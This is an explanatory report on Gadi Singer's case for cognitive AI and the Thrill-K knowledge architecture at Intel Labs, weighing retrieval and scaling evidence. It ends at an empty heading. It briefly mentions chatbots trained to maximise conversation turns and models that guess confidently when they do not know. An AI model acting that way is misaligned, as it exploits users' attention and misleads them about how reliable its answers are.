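# Gadi Singer's case for cognitive AI at Intel Labs

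## Why Singer thought deep learning was not enough, 2018 to early 2021

Gadi Singer, a vice president at Intel Labs, gave the name "cognitive AI" to a coming phase of artificial intelligence. Its systems would reason, form abstractions and adapt to unfamiliar situations, but would still fall short of general intelligence. From 2020 Singer argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, would not produce such systems by itself. He wanted to connect the networks to explicit stores of facts, classes, causes and rules that programs could look up and people could read. He made this case in blog posts, essays and one conference paper written with six Intel colleagues.

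### From processors to cognitive computing

Singer joined Intel in 1983 and spent most of his career on chips and the software around them. Intel (2018) credits him with helping create the first Pentium processor and leading development of the first Xeon and Atom processors. His work in AI also began with hardware. In *Cognitive Computing Research* (2020), Singer says that an Intel laboratory for convolutional neural networks, a design well suited to images, was founded in 2012. By late 2017, according to insideHPC's *Intel and the Coming AI Revolution* (2017), he was overseeing the architecture of the Nervana Neural Network Processor, a chip for deep learning.

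In The Next Web's *Intel’s AI strategy for 2019 goes beyond chips* (2018), Singer came across as a believer in deep learning who thought the method was only getting started. Singer (2021), in *Understanding of and by Deep Knowledge*, traced his interest in a more knowledge-based approach to the mid-2010s, when he was working on deep learning products. In January 2018 he had written a post about the capabilities that would take AI from recognition to understanding. Two and a half years later, Singer (2020), in *Next, Machines Get Wiser*, wrote that most deep learning applications still lacked those capabilities. He expected the networks to keep improving at recognising images, translating and recommending, but he did not expect those improvements to produce reasoning.

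In June 2020 Singer announced a new group at Intel Labs, Cognitive Computing Research, to address weaknesses in deep learning. These included poor explanations, poor reasoning, and the large amount of new data that a network needs before it can work in a new field. The group would combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning and with knowledge graphs, which are databases that record things as points and the relations between them as labelled links. The announcement and the posts that followed in July 2020 and January 2021 set a direction and gave arguments for it, but reported no experiments.

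### Networks, symbols and mixtures of the two

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training one end to end means fitting the whole function at once, from raw input to final output. For translation, engineers supply sentences with their translations rather than grammar rules, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those translations. Whatever the network retains from training is in its weights, so researchers call it parametric memory. *Thrill-K Architecture* (Singer, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which has no other source of information when it answers a question.

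Symbolic AI is the older approach, and most ordinary software works on the same principle. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, reduces it to variables, the values they can take, the binding of a variable to a value, and operations on variables. He gives the example of school algebra, where the rule y = x + 2 holds for every number, including numbers nobody has tried, because the rule does not depend on examples. The drawback is that these operations do not explain how a system learns. Marcus had also conceded in *Deep Learning* (2018) that purely symbolic systems had often proved brittle, though he pointed out that their builders had far less data and computing power.

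Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic methods, loosely or tightly. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) describe loose systems, in which a network and a symbolic program pass results to each other, and much tighter ones. In a Logic Tensor Network, for instance, the designer translates logical statements into the loss function, the error score that training is meant to reduce, so violating them raises the score. Singer preferred to keep the knowledge outside the network. Marcus's best commercial example, Google Search, is of this looser kind and uses both a symbolic knowledge graph and neural language models. He acknowledges that he knows of no detailed public account of how much each contributes.

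### What Singer took from Bengio, Chollet and DARPA

In *Deep Knowledge as the Key to Higher Machine Intelligence*, Singer (2021) grouped three existing descriptions of what AI lacked under the term "cognitive AI".

In a December 2019 keynote, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, borrowed two labels from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive, habitual thinking, and System 2 is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thinking. Bengio said deep learning had reached System 1 and now had to reach System 2.

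François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, supplied the idea of broad generalization, the ability to handle "unknown unknowns" across a wide domain. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill. He argued for judging intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for.

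The remaining description was the "third wave" of AI, a term from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA called hand-written rules the first wave and statistical learning the second. Third-wave systems would build explanatory models of real-world phenomena and adapt to context.

Singer read the three descriptions as signs of one approaching shift, and he expected the new abilities to emerge by 2025. The descriptions agree less than they appear to, because they overlap only on what is missing. Neither Bengio's nor Chollet's supports the case for a knowledge base. Bengio wanted to reach System 2 by extending deep learning. Chollet recalls that AI researchers once widely believed they could solve intelligence by encoding human skills as rules and human knowledge in explicit databases, and he considers the result a failure because the programs performed the tasks without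 being intelligent.

### The case, premise by premise

Singer begins his own argument with what deep learning does well. A network receives a sentence as a row of words and a picture as a grid of pixels. Singer calls such data broad and shallow, meaning that there is a lot of it and it has little structure beyond position. The network finds statistical regularities that connect inputs to outputs, which is enough for perception and prediction.

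Regularities of this kind can fail when the world stops resembling the training data, a condition that researchers call out-of-distribution. In an example from Marcus, a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. It then correctly copies even numbers that were not in its training data, such as 1110, but when given 1111 it typically returns 1110. Both "copy every digit" and "copy the first three and write 0" fit the training data, and the network has learned the second. Adding layers did not help in Marcus's 1998 tests. The result concerns one family of networks, and Marcus grants that many tricks would fix this particular case, but it shows that a network can score perfectly on familiar data without learning the underlying rule.

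Bengio accepted this premise. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) contrast E = mc², which holds whatever else changes, with an equation that sets a country's output this year at 1.05 times last year's, plus noise. The output equation may describe a particular stretch of history, but it breaks down when conditions change.

Singer therefore asked for models of the second type, written down explicitly. His examples were E = mc² and, more practically, hydroplaning, in which a film of water lifts a car's tyres off the road and the driver loses grip. He gives the hydroplaning example in two sentences, and what follows is a rough expansion. Suppose a driving system has learned from many recorded journeys in which wet roads made braking distances somewhat longer. In deeper water at a higher speed, it extends that gentle trend, because nothing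 in its data shows where grip collapses. A physical model has separate variables for speed, water depth and the state of the tyres, and equations for how they interact. An engineer can enter a combination that no car in the record met, and the equations still predict the result, including the sudden loss of control.

The example is a good one, partly because physics suits it so well. Even so, someone must have written the right equations, and the car's sensors must estimate the water depth. Singer proposed combining such models with deep learning, which would plausibly handle the sensing. It is harder to model the many things on a road that have no comparable equations, such as what a distracted cyclist will do next. Singer included psychological and social models, but he allowed that real-world models are usually empirical and sometimes messy, and a messier model differs less from the statistical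 extrapolation it was supposed to replace.

In his other example, a knowledge base holds facts about birds, passerines (the perching birds) and sparrows. Adding a single link, that the chestnut sparrow is a sparrow, lets the system immediately conclude that chestnut sparrows have feathers and lay eggs. Nobody has to enter those facts, because each class inherits the properties of the class above it. A correction to the facts about birds likewise reaches every species below. Inheritance needs a way to handle exceptions, such as penguins, which are birds but cannot fly, and logicians have developed methods of default reasoning to do this.

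The sparrow example also illustrates the last premise, that people can inspect explicit knowledge. A language model trained on a lot of text about birds might well give the right answer about the chestnut sparrow's eggs. The knowledge base can give the answer and also show the chain from chestnut sparrow to sparrow to passerine to bird, so a reader who finds a mistake knows which link to change.

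### Reliability, explanation and size

In his posts, Singer tends to present the benefits of structured knowledge together, but a system can have some without others. Explainability does not guarantee reliability, since a rule that anyone can read may be false, and a network may be dependable in practice even if no one can say how it works. A developer could also make a network smaller by moving facts into an outside store of plain text, without using causal models or class hierarchies.

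Singer and colleagues list separate goals in the opening of their conference paper, which shares its title with Singer's April 2021 essay, *The Rise of Cognitive AI*. They call for more robust and extensible models, a categorical increase in machine cognition, and greater efficiency. They quantify only the efficiency goal, which is to cut parameters by two to three orders of magnitude without losing accuracy. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would shrink to between 175 million and 1.75 billion.

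Their reason was the growth of computing needs. They cite an estimate that the demands of language models had been doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly elevenfold a year, and they judged the trend unsustainable. They thought known methods of shrinking a network, such as pruning away connections or training a small network to imitate a large one, brought only incremental or task-specific savings. They therefore proposed changing where the information is stored. The target would also have suited Intel, though that is no objection to the argument. In the 2018 interview with The Next Web, Singer conceded that Intel's rival Nvidia handled much of the work of training networks, but claimed that Intel's general-purpose processors handled most of the work of running them.

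The claim about size is the easiest of the three to test, because it only involves comparing the parameter counts of two equally accurate systems. Testing the claim about reliability requires trials on unfamiliar cases, and testing the claim about explanation requires checking that the displayed chain of facts actually produced the answer.

### Whether the missing abilities need explicit symbols

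Even if AI needed causal models, abstraction and reasoning, as Singer argued, it does not follow that engineers must supply them as symbols in a separate store. Singer saw that the field was split on this, and his July 2020 post put the choice as "To DL or not to DL". He cited another Turing Award winner, Leslie Valiant, who holds that intelligent behaviour rests on learning from experience and on reasoning from what one has learned. Like Singer's list, this describes what a system must do, rather than how. Kahneman came closer to describing a mechanism when he said, as quoted by d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, that System 2 involves some manipulation of symbols. But he was talking about people, who do this with a network of neurons.

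Goyal and Bengio proposed to get the same abilities within deep learning by adding inductive biases, built-in preferences that steer a learning system towards some solutions over others. Existing networks already have several. A convolutional network, for example, treats an object the same way wherever it appears in an image. Goyal and Bengio wanted to add preferences, modelled on conscious thought, for solutions in which high-level variables act as causes, each variable depends directly on only a few others, and a change in the world usually alters only one mechanism.

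They support this with an experiment that Bengio and other colleagues had published in 2019. Take two correlated variables, A and B, where A is in fact the cause. Data from one setting cannot reveal the direction, since the probabilities factor equally well either way:

P(A, B) = P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B)

The experimenters then changed the distribution of A and let two trained models adapt, one built on each factoring. The model with the correct direction adapted faster, and its advantage was greatest after 10 to 30 new examples. It adapted faster because it had less to revise. If each variable has ten possible values, the correct model needs to revise only P(A), which has 9 free numbers, while the other model generally has to revise all 99. A system can therefore use adaptation speed as a training signal to learn which variable is the cause, without anyone writing the causal rule down.

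This result is awkward for Singer because the causal structure was obtained by the statistical means he thought insufficient. It is also a very small result, from a simulation with only two variables, both given in advance. Goyal and Bengio say that combining their proposed biases efficiently in one system remains an open question. They also thought that more data and computing power were important but insufficient, which puts them closer to Singer than the slogan about deep learning suggests.

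The more radical challenge came from Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described a pattern that had recurred over seventy years of research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but progress levels off and a general method with much more computing power overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the programs that encoded human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features displaced hand-designed ones. Sutton concluded that developers should build in only the methods for finding things out. He wanted agents "that can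 discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", which is an argument against building in a knowledge base of facts about sparrows.

Marcus answered that Sutton had drawn his examples from closed domains, where the task is fixed in advance, such as playing a game, labelling an object or transcribing speech. Common sense, he argued, has no such limits. Nobody could have trained a system on the problem that faced the Apollo 13 crew, who had to improvise an air filter from what was on board. As evidence he cited errors made by GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Given a prompt saying that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, it placed the clothes at "my mom's house". The distinction between closed and open domains is fair, though Sutton had also claimed that statistics and computation came to dominate all of language processing. The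 GPT-2 errors are weaker evidence, because Sutton's thesis is about what happens as computing power grows over many years, and the failures of one model at one size cannot refute it.

Marcus and Sutton could both cite AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, in support of their views. Marcus counts it as a hybrid because it searches a symbolic tree of possible moves and plays worse with its neural networks alone. Sutton considers search one of the two general methods that scale with computation, so for him AlphaGo confirms his lesson. They differ here over whether the built-in part is a procedure or a body of knowledge. Singer's proposal requires built-in knowledge, which Sutton warned against.

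Marcus was more conciliatory toward Bengio. He was sympathetic to learning causes from changes in distribution but doubted that it would suffice, mainly because he considered symbol manipulation the only known mechanism for handling abstract knowledge reliably. That was a sensible reason to invest in symbol manipulation in 2020, but the lack of a known alternative doesn't prove that nothing else could work. Marcus himself noted that neural networks can be built to manipulate symbols internally. He also reported that in their December 2019 debate, Bengio had talked of passing variables by name, a standard symbolic technique.

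Singer's January 2021 post does not mention Sutton and replies only briefly to Bengio. Singer held that explicit concepts with overtly defined relations would explain and predict well beyond what a learned mapping could, and he relied on the hydroplaning and sparrow examples as support. These examples show that explicit models are sufficient for certain tasks, but Bengio had asked whether they are necessary. Two other points in Singer's writing do bear on Sutton's argument. Sutton counted on the cost of computation continuing to fall exponentially, but demand that increases elevenfold a year grows faster than any such fall could offset. Singer also did not intend people to write the whole knowledge base by hand. In May 2021 he suggested starting from curated collections and letting machine learning add new entities and relations.

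In the same May 2021 post, Singer endorsed Marcus's paper as offering a similar perspective, but he stated his own requirement more loosely. He wrote that the knowledge he wanted "may be implementable in various forms" and that systems would differ in how they divided the work between the neural network and the symbolic store.

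## The proposed design and its three tiers of knowledge, 2021 to 2022

Between March and October 2021, Singer turned his general case for structured knowledge into a design. He listed the kinds of knowledge a system should hold, sorted AI systems by where they keep their information, and proposed an architecture called Thrill-K, which uses its fastest source of knowledge first and slower ones only when necessary.

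### Six dimensions of knowledge

In May 2021 Singer divided "deep knowledge", his term for structured knowledge of several kinds, into six dimensions. He counted common sense as part of all six rather than as a seventh dimension. The fable and the dose in the table were added for this report as illustrations, and the other examples come from his posts.

| Dimension | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
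| Descriptive knowledge | Things, classes, properties and relations | A sparrow is a bird, so it has feathers |
| Models of the world | Formal or rough accounts of how things behave, including causes and procedures | The physics of a car losing its grip on a wet road |
| Stories | Shared narratives through which people interpret events | The boy who cried wolf, without which "crying wolf" makes little sense |
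| Context and source | The conditions under which a statement holds, and where it came from | A dose that applies only to adults, with the leaflet that gives it |
| Values and priorities | Judgements of what is good, bad or dangerous | "get lunch; avoid being lunch" |
| Concept references | Identifiers that join up everything about one concept | One label for a dog, linked to "dog", "chien" and the sound of barking |

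A concept reference contains only pointers to knowledge, so it is subject to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990 called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese. A reference that joins "dog" to "chien" has the same problem. Singer's references also point to sights and sounds, but a stored photograph is just another entry unless the system can recognise a dog it has not met before. In his design, a neural network would have to recognise the dog and pass the right identifier to the knowledge base. Harnad favoured a hybrid of roughly this kind. The grounding would therefore come from the network, and the references would only connect it to the knowledge base. It is unclear what the network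 would recognise for a concept such as debt, which has no characteristic look or sound.

The store of values has a similar limit. Singer describes its entries as the system's "subjective assertion" about what matters, and as a foundation for accountability. An auditor can read a written list of priorities, and a developer can correct it with one edit. But even a correct list can have no effect. If a medical assistant's list ranks safety above a quick reply, the program must still consult the list before replying, and the network must recognise that the patient's question is about safety.

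### Where a system keeps its information

In *Seat of Knowledge*, Singer (2021) sorted systems into three classes. A Class 1 system, such as GPT-3, uses only its weights and the question. A Class 2 system stores some information in its weights and retrieves the rest from text, tables or simple graphs as it runs. One example is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages, often from Wikipedia, and a language model uses them to write the answer. A Class 3 system also retrieves information, but from deep knowledge.

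Singer illustrates the last difference with the question of whether chestnut sparrows lay eggs. A Class 2 system searches for a passage about chestnut sparrows and may find one that never mentions eggs, while a Class 3 system can infer the answer by inheritance.

Singer expected Class 3 to become central to AI, but the results he cited for retrieval in this post came from Class 2. For example, he noted that every winning entry in Google's 2020 EfficientQA competition used retrieval. One winner fitted 2.4 million question-answer pairs into a system limited to 500 megabytes. Results like this support keeping facts outside the network, but they do not show that the facts need causes, classes or values attached.

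### The evidence for retrieval

Singer cited GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to show how inefficient it is to store facts in weights. He gave 5% for a model with 100 million parameters and 63% for the full model with 175 billion. The figures in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the original GPT-3 paper, are close to his, at 4.15% and 64.3%. Some of the gain probably comes from better interpretation of the questions rather than from storing more facts.

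The same paper compares GPT-3 with RAG, with mixed results. Given 64 sample questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA without looking anything up, against 68.0% for RAG. RAG led on the two other sets, by 44.5% to 29.9% on Natural Questions and by 45.5% to 41.5% on WebQuestions, though its developers had trained it specifically for these tasks.

RAG came near GPT-3's accuracy with well under a billion trainable parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3 had. Singer and his colleagues wanted this kind of reduction in size. But RAG also searched an index of 21 million passages, equivalent to 15.3 billion parameters by the GPT-3 paper's count. With the index included, RAG was only about eleven times smaller than GPT-3.

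Singer's other main exhibit was kNN-LM, a language model with an added memory that Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built at Stanford and Facebook. They first ran a trained model over a large collection of text. At each word they saved a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system computes the vector for the current text, finds the saved vectors nearest to it and lets the words attached to them vote, with nearer ones counting for more. It then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

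p(word) = λ × p(vote) + (1 − λ) × p(model)

In one test, a text about the first New Zealand rugby team to wear all black broke off after "a significant impact on the". The model alone gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The memory held a very similar sentence about the team's captain, and the vote gave the word a probability of 0.998.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 19.59, and the same model trained on about 3 billion scored 15.17. When they gave the first model a datastore of the 3 billion tokens, it scored 13.73, better than the model trained on all of them. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to outperform that model.

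Singer reported this correctly, but it doesn't fully support his argument. The researchers used the same architecture throughout, so retrieval replaced training data, not parameters. Singer also wrote that a few ordinary processors could train the compact model, but the paper's roughly two hours of processor time went to building an index of 103 million entries after the model had been trained.

Later work found further limits to this result. According to *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), the method lowered perplexity by 2.29 points for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, but by only 0.80 for one with 774 million. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tried the method on newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It helped with simple tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, but generally made reasoning worse. Even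 when they ensured that the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours, accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different places, rose from about 25% to only 50%. This supports Singer's view that loose retrieval is not enough, although it does not show that a structured store would do better.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of memorising against retrieving in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them datastores of different sizes. In the median case, one token of stored text per parameter brought 91% of the largest gain they saw. Retrieval raised the probability that smaller models gave to the correct answer more than it did for larger models, but it raised larger models' accuracy more on most of the multiple-choice tests. These results weaken the case for pairing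 a small network with a vast library, at least when the library is plain text.

### Thrill-K, step by step

Thrill-K divides knowledge into three tiers. The name plays on 3LK, Singer's abbreviation of "three levels of knowledge". Instantaneous knowledge is stored in the network's weights, standby knowledge is in a structured knowledge base attached to the network, and external knowledge is anywhere else, such as in a collection of documents or sensor readings. When the network's confidence in an answer is low, the system uses the knowledge base, and if that is not enough, an outside source.

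Decision Management Community's *Three Levels of Knowledge* excerpts Singer's original article, including his example of a doctor whose patient asks about taking two medicines together. The following illustration applies that example to a machine, using invented confidence scores and an invented rule that the system answers directly only when its confidence is 0.90 or above.

In the first case, the patient takes a heart medicine and asks about a common painkiller. Doctors routinely prescribe the two together, the network's confidence is 0.97, and the system approves the combination without looking anything up.

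Next the patient asks about a less common drug for a lung infection. The system's confidence is 0.55, so it queries the knowledge base. Suppose it finds that a liver enzyme breaks down the heart medicine, and that the lung drug blocks this enzyme. Neither entry mentions the combination, but together they imply that the heart medicine will build up in the blood, so the system advises against taking both. Singer's doctor does much the same when she reasons from how the drugs work.

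Finally, the patient asks about a COVID-19 treatment approved last month. The system's confidence is 0.30 and its knowledge base has no entry for the treatment, so it searches recent studies, as the doctor would.

Singer matched the first two tiers to Bengio's example of a driver on a familiar route and then on a difficult, unfamiliar one, though Bengio wanted deep learning itself to handle both. Singer added the third tier for a driver who finds the road blocked and takes out a phone.

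### The cost argument

The main reason for the tiers was efficiency. An ordinary dense network uses all its weights to produce each word of an answer, so keeping a fact that someone needs once a year at hand takes as much computation as keeping the rules of grammar there. Singer (2021), in *No One Rung to Rule Them All*, compared this unfavourably with computer hardware, where a small, fast memory responds within a nanosecond and a much larger, cheaper store takes about a tenth of a second. He suggested that the three tiers might be giga-, tera- and zetta-scale, based on the 11 billion parameters of Google's T5 model, the capacity of an average hard disk and a year of internet traffic. These are three different kinds of quantity, so they illustrate the idea of tiers without showing how large each should be.

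His figures for the cost of progress came from Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. In statistical theory, error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so cutting the error to 1/k of its former size takes k² times as much data. If the number of parameters has to grow in step with the data, it also rises by k². Training cost depends on the product of the two:

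k² × k² = k⁴

Halving the error (k = 2) therefore takes 4 times the data and 16 times the computation. Cutting it to a tenth (k = 10) takes 100 times the data and 10,000 times the computation. GPT-3 reportedly cost at least $4.6 million to train, so at constant prices those two improvements would cost about $74 million and $46 billion.

These are theoretical minimums, and computation grew faster in practice. For image recognition on the ImageNet benchmark, Thompson and colleagues estimated that it had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so doubling performance would take 512 times the computation and improving it tenfold would take a billion times. They named neuro-symbolic methods as one possible way to avoid this growth. They also warned that models built on expert knowledge need little computation but stop improving if the experts have left out something important.

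Singer was right that progress along the existing path would be enormously expensive, but he was wrong to infer that this would soon force the industry onto a different one. It didn't, because companies paid for the growth while engineers cut the cost of each answer. In February 2026 Amazon alone expected about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. Meanwhile, the price of using a model of given ability fell sharply. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens when Singer wrote. In July 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini, a far more capable model, at 60 cents per million tokens of output. Developers also found ways to avoid running the whole network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

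### Confidence and upkeep

Thrill-K consults its knowledge base only when the network is unsure. If a fourth patient asks about a dangerous combination and the network approves it with a confidence of 0.96, the system answers without checking the entry that would have prevented the mistake. The design therefore needs good calibration, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time.

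Language models have been poor at recognizing when they don't know an answer, partly because of how developers test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI illustrated the problem by comparing two of its models on a set of hard factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. If Thrill-K looked something up only when the model declined to answer, it would almost never open the knowledge base with the older model. With the newer one it would do so for about half the questions, a large improvement, but it would still answer about a quarter of all the questions wrongly without checking. Developers could require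 a lookup for every question about medicines, whatever the confidence score, which would be safer but would give up the speed that justified the first tier.

Someone also has to build the knowledge base and keep it current, as Singer and colleagues acknowledge. Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, is a discouraging precedent. It took well over a thousand person-years and did not produce the general intelligence he hoped for. Singer suggested starting from OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc's catalogue of concepts, but its owner had discontinued it in 2017. His plan to let machine learning extend the knowledge base would save a great deal of labour, but it would also add the network's mistakes, which would look as authoritative as the other entries.

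### Showing a source and explaining a decision

Singer counted explainability among the advantages of retrieval, because a system like RAG can show the user the passages it retrieved. This record of where information came from, called provenance, lets a reader check whether a passage supports the answer. It does not establish that the passage produced the answer, because the model may have relied on its weights and might have given the same answer without the passage. One way to find out is to remove the passage, or change a fact in it, and see whether the answer changes.

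The memory's contribution to a kNN-LM prediction is easy to calculate. The best setting for λ in the paper's main test was 0.25. At that setting, the memory's vote in the rugby example adds 0.25 × 0.998, or about 0.25, to the final probability, and the model adds 0.75 × 0.124, or about 0.09. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the memory, almost all of it from one sentence. The calculation does not explain why the system treated the two sentences as similar, because that depends on vectors nobody can read.

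Thrill-K's middle tier could explain decisions better if a logic program derives them. The two facts about the enzyme would then explain the warning about the lung drug, because the program derived the warning from them. If a neural network reads those facts and writes the warning instead, the user again knows only what information the network was given.

### The missing experiment

Singer and colleagues report no experiment, so Thrill-K has no measured savings or accuracy score. A fair test would compare it with an ordinary model and with plain RAG at the same total cost, and the result could depend on which costs are counted. Emadi (2026) reviews such comparisons in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* and finds that they often leave out costs or give the system information it would not have in real use. For Thrill-K, the total would have to include building and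 updating the knowledge base and training whatever produces the confidence scores. The test would also need questions whose answers nobody had entered in advance, since structured knowledge should beat a text search on those. On an undated page about the three levels of knowledge, Intel says it was still developing the technical specifications for a unified architecture with academic and business partners.

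## How the argument changed after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

In August 2022, Singer shifted his focus from what an AI system should know to what it should be able to do. In *Beyond Input-Output Reasoning*, Singer (2022) imagined an office assistant called "Mr. AI", built from the best neural networks of the day, and predicted that its employer would probably fire it before the end of the workday. It would forget context, adapt badly to new demands, give advice without knowing whether the advice was sound, and be unable to make even a simple plan. Singer made a partial exception for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

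### Four missing properties

Singer thought Mr. AI lacked four things that people have. The first was a world model, an internal model of the surroundings used to try out "what if" scenarios before acting. A network that maps inputs straight to outputs has to allow for every way a situation might unfold, and Singer argued that this quickly becomes unmanageable. If five people share a workshop and each chooses among three actions at each of four moments, together they can produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. A simulator needs only a model of each person and some rules for how they interact, and adding a sixth person means adding one more model. This is a good argument for building simulators from separate parts, but it is less convincing against networks, which don't have to store each sequence separately. The simulator also still needs some way to choose which of the 3.5 billion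 sequences to run.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or is paying attention to. It is why people don't mention the cookies in the breakroom to a colleague on a diet. Singer pointed out that developers often trained social chatbots to maximise the number of turns in a conversation, which rewards holding someone's attention without requiring a model of their mind. He wanted a structured model of each user that a program could reason over and update predictably.

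The other two properties, continual learning and late-binding context, are easy to confuse. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while in use, whereas developers usually train a network once and then leave its weights fixed. Late-binding context means using the latest relevant information when making a decision. An assistant that checks today's calendar before proposing a meeting uses late-binding context. If it also learns that the client dislikes mornings and remembers this next month, it is learning continually. Retrieval can easily supply the calendar, but it helps much less with the world model.

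### What Singer conceded to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the essay. In a post the following spring, Singer wrote that machines had made a "categorical leap" in communicating with people. Users had previously needed skill in wording their requests, but now high school students could get impressive results. He reported that ChatGPT had passed the US medical licensing exams and earned a B to B− on a business school final. GPT-4, its successor, had reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, compared with the 10th for ChatGPT.

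This was a substantial concession. Singer and his colleagues had called for a categorical increase in machine cognition and expected structured knowledge to help produce it, but ChatGPT had no knowledge base. Singer credited its conversational ability to further training on human feedback, which changes only the model's weights.

Singer still found four elements missing: trustworthy answers, an understanding of people's loose, unfinished speech, responses tailored to the individual user, and a sense of shared purpose. ChatGPT invented facts and had difficulty identifying its sources and answering questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. In the business exam, it made mistakes in sixth-grade math. Singer also listed weaknesses in logical reasoning and in breaking a goal into smaller tasks.

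Singer again proposed Thrill-K, with its three tiers of knowledge, but only for the limitations related to knowledge. Retrieval could plausibly help with sources and recent facts. He did not explain how the tiers would improve arithmetic or planning, and developers have since made large gains in both by training the networks themselves.

Explicit knowledge was still part of Singer's programme after ChatGPT appeared. In the abstract for *Are we there yet?* (Singer, 2023), a talk at Stanford on 2 May, he asked whether models like GPT-4 had moved beyond statistical correlation to truly understanding the world, and whether "deep structured knowledge" could help reach higher machine intelligence. He also described Thrill-K as a key component of cognitive AI.

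### The case for nimble models

By July Singer's emphasis had shifted to model size. In *Survival of the Fittest*, he called generative models with fewer than about 15 billion parameters "nimble" and predicted a small number of giant models and "a giant number of small, more nimble AI models". He based the limit on the strong results he had seen from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-4 had reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, about 500 times the $200,000 quoted for MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

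Singer separated three competencies in a model: thinking, which includes understanding language, reasoning and planning; particular functions, such as writing code or reading charts; and knowledge of facts. He argued that a business application needs only some of the functions and can retrieve most of the facts. If thinking doesn't require great size either, a small model can match a giant one within its field. He expected giant models to remain better at tasks nobody had planned for, and to be used to train the small ones.

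Singer's argument depends almost entirely on its premise about thinking, which he stated cautiously. He wrote that it was "not clear" that thinking abilities required massive models, and that the available tests of those abilities were rudimentary. It is also uncertain how cleanly thinking can be separated from knowledge. A model that retrieves a paper on drug interactions needs a fair amount of knowledge about drugs to interpret it, and it can't look up every word.

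### What the PopQA result measured

Singer supported the claim about knowing with a comparison in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model with retrieval performed as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it. Mallen, Asai and colleagues reported the comparison in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They used fixed templates, such as "What is [name]'s occupation?", to turn facts from Wikidata, a public database, into about 14,000 questions. They called the set PopQA because they also recorded each subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. In the retrieval runs, a search program added one paragraph from Wikipedia to each question.

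The results support Singer's point that a model's weights are a poor place to store obscure facts. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right, and the much larger GPT-3 got only 19%. Larger models improved mostly on questions about well-known subjects.

But the small model matched a large one that had no access to the paragraphs. GPT-3 also improved with retrieval, from about 34% to 41%. To save money, the researchers had given the smaller models 15 worked examples with each question and GPT-3 none. The experiment therefore shows that retrieval can make up for a great deal of missing memory, but not that size stops mattering once both models can look things up.

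Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of the questions, but it also made a correct answer wrong on 10%. GPT-3 correctly answered a question about the singer-songwriter Michael Shelley by itself, then changed its answer when the search returned a mathematician of the same name. Mallen and colleagues got their best score, 46.5%, by using retrieval with GPT-3 only for questions about less popular subjects. This is close to the idea behind Thrill-K, but with popularity in place of the network's confidence. The method did little for models under 10 billion parameters, which could answer so few questions unaided that they needed retrieval for almost all of them.

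These questions each concern a single fact about a named thing. Mallen and colleagues left open whether the findings extend to common sense, and the test has little bearing on the reports and analyses that Singer expected businesses to want.

### Vicuna, Orca and the problem of imitation

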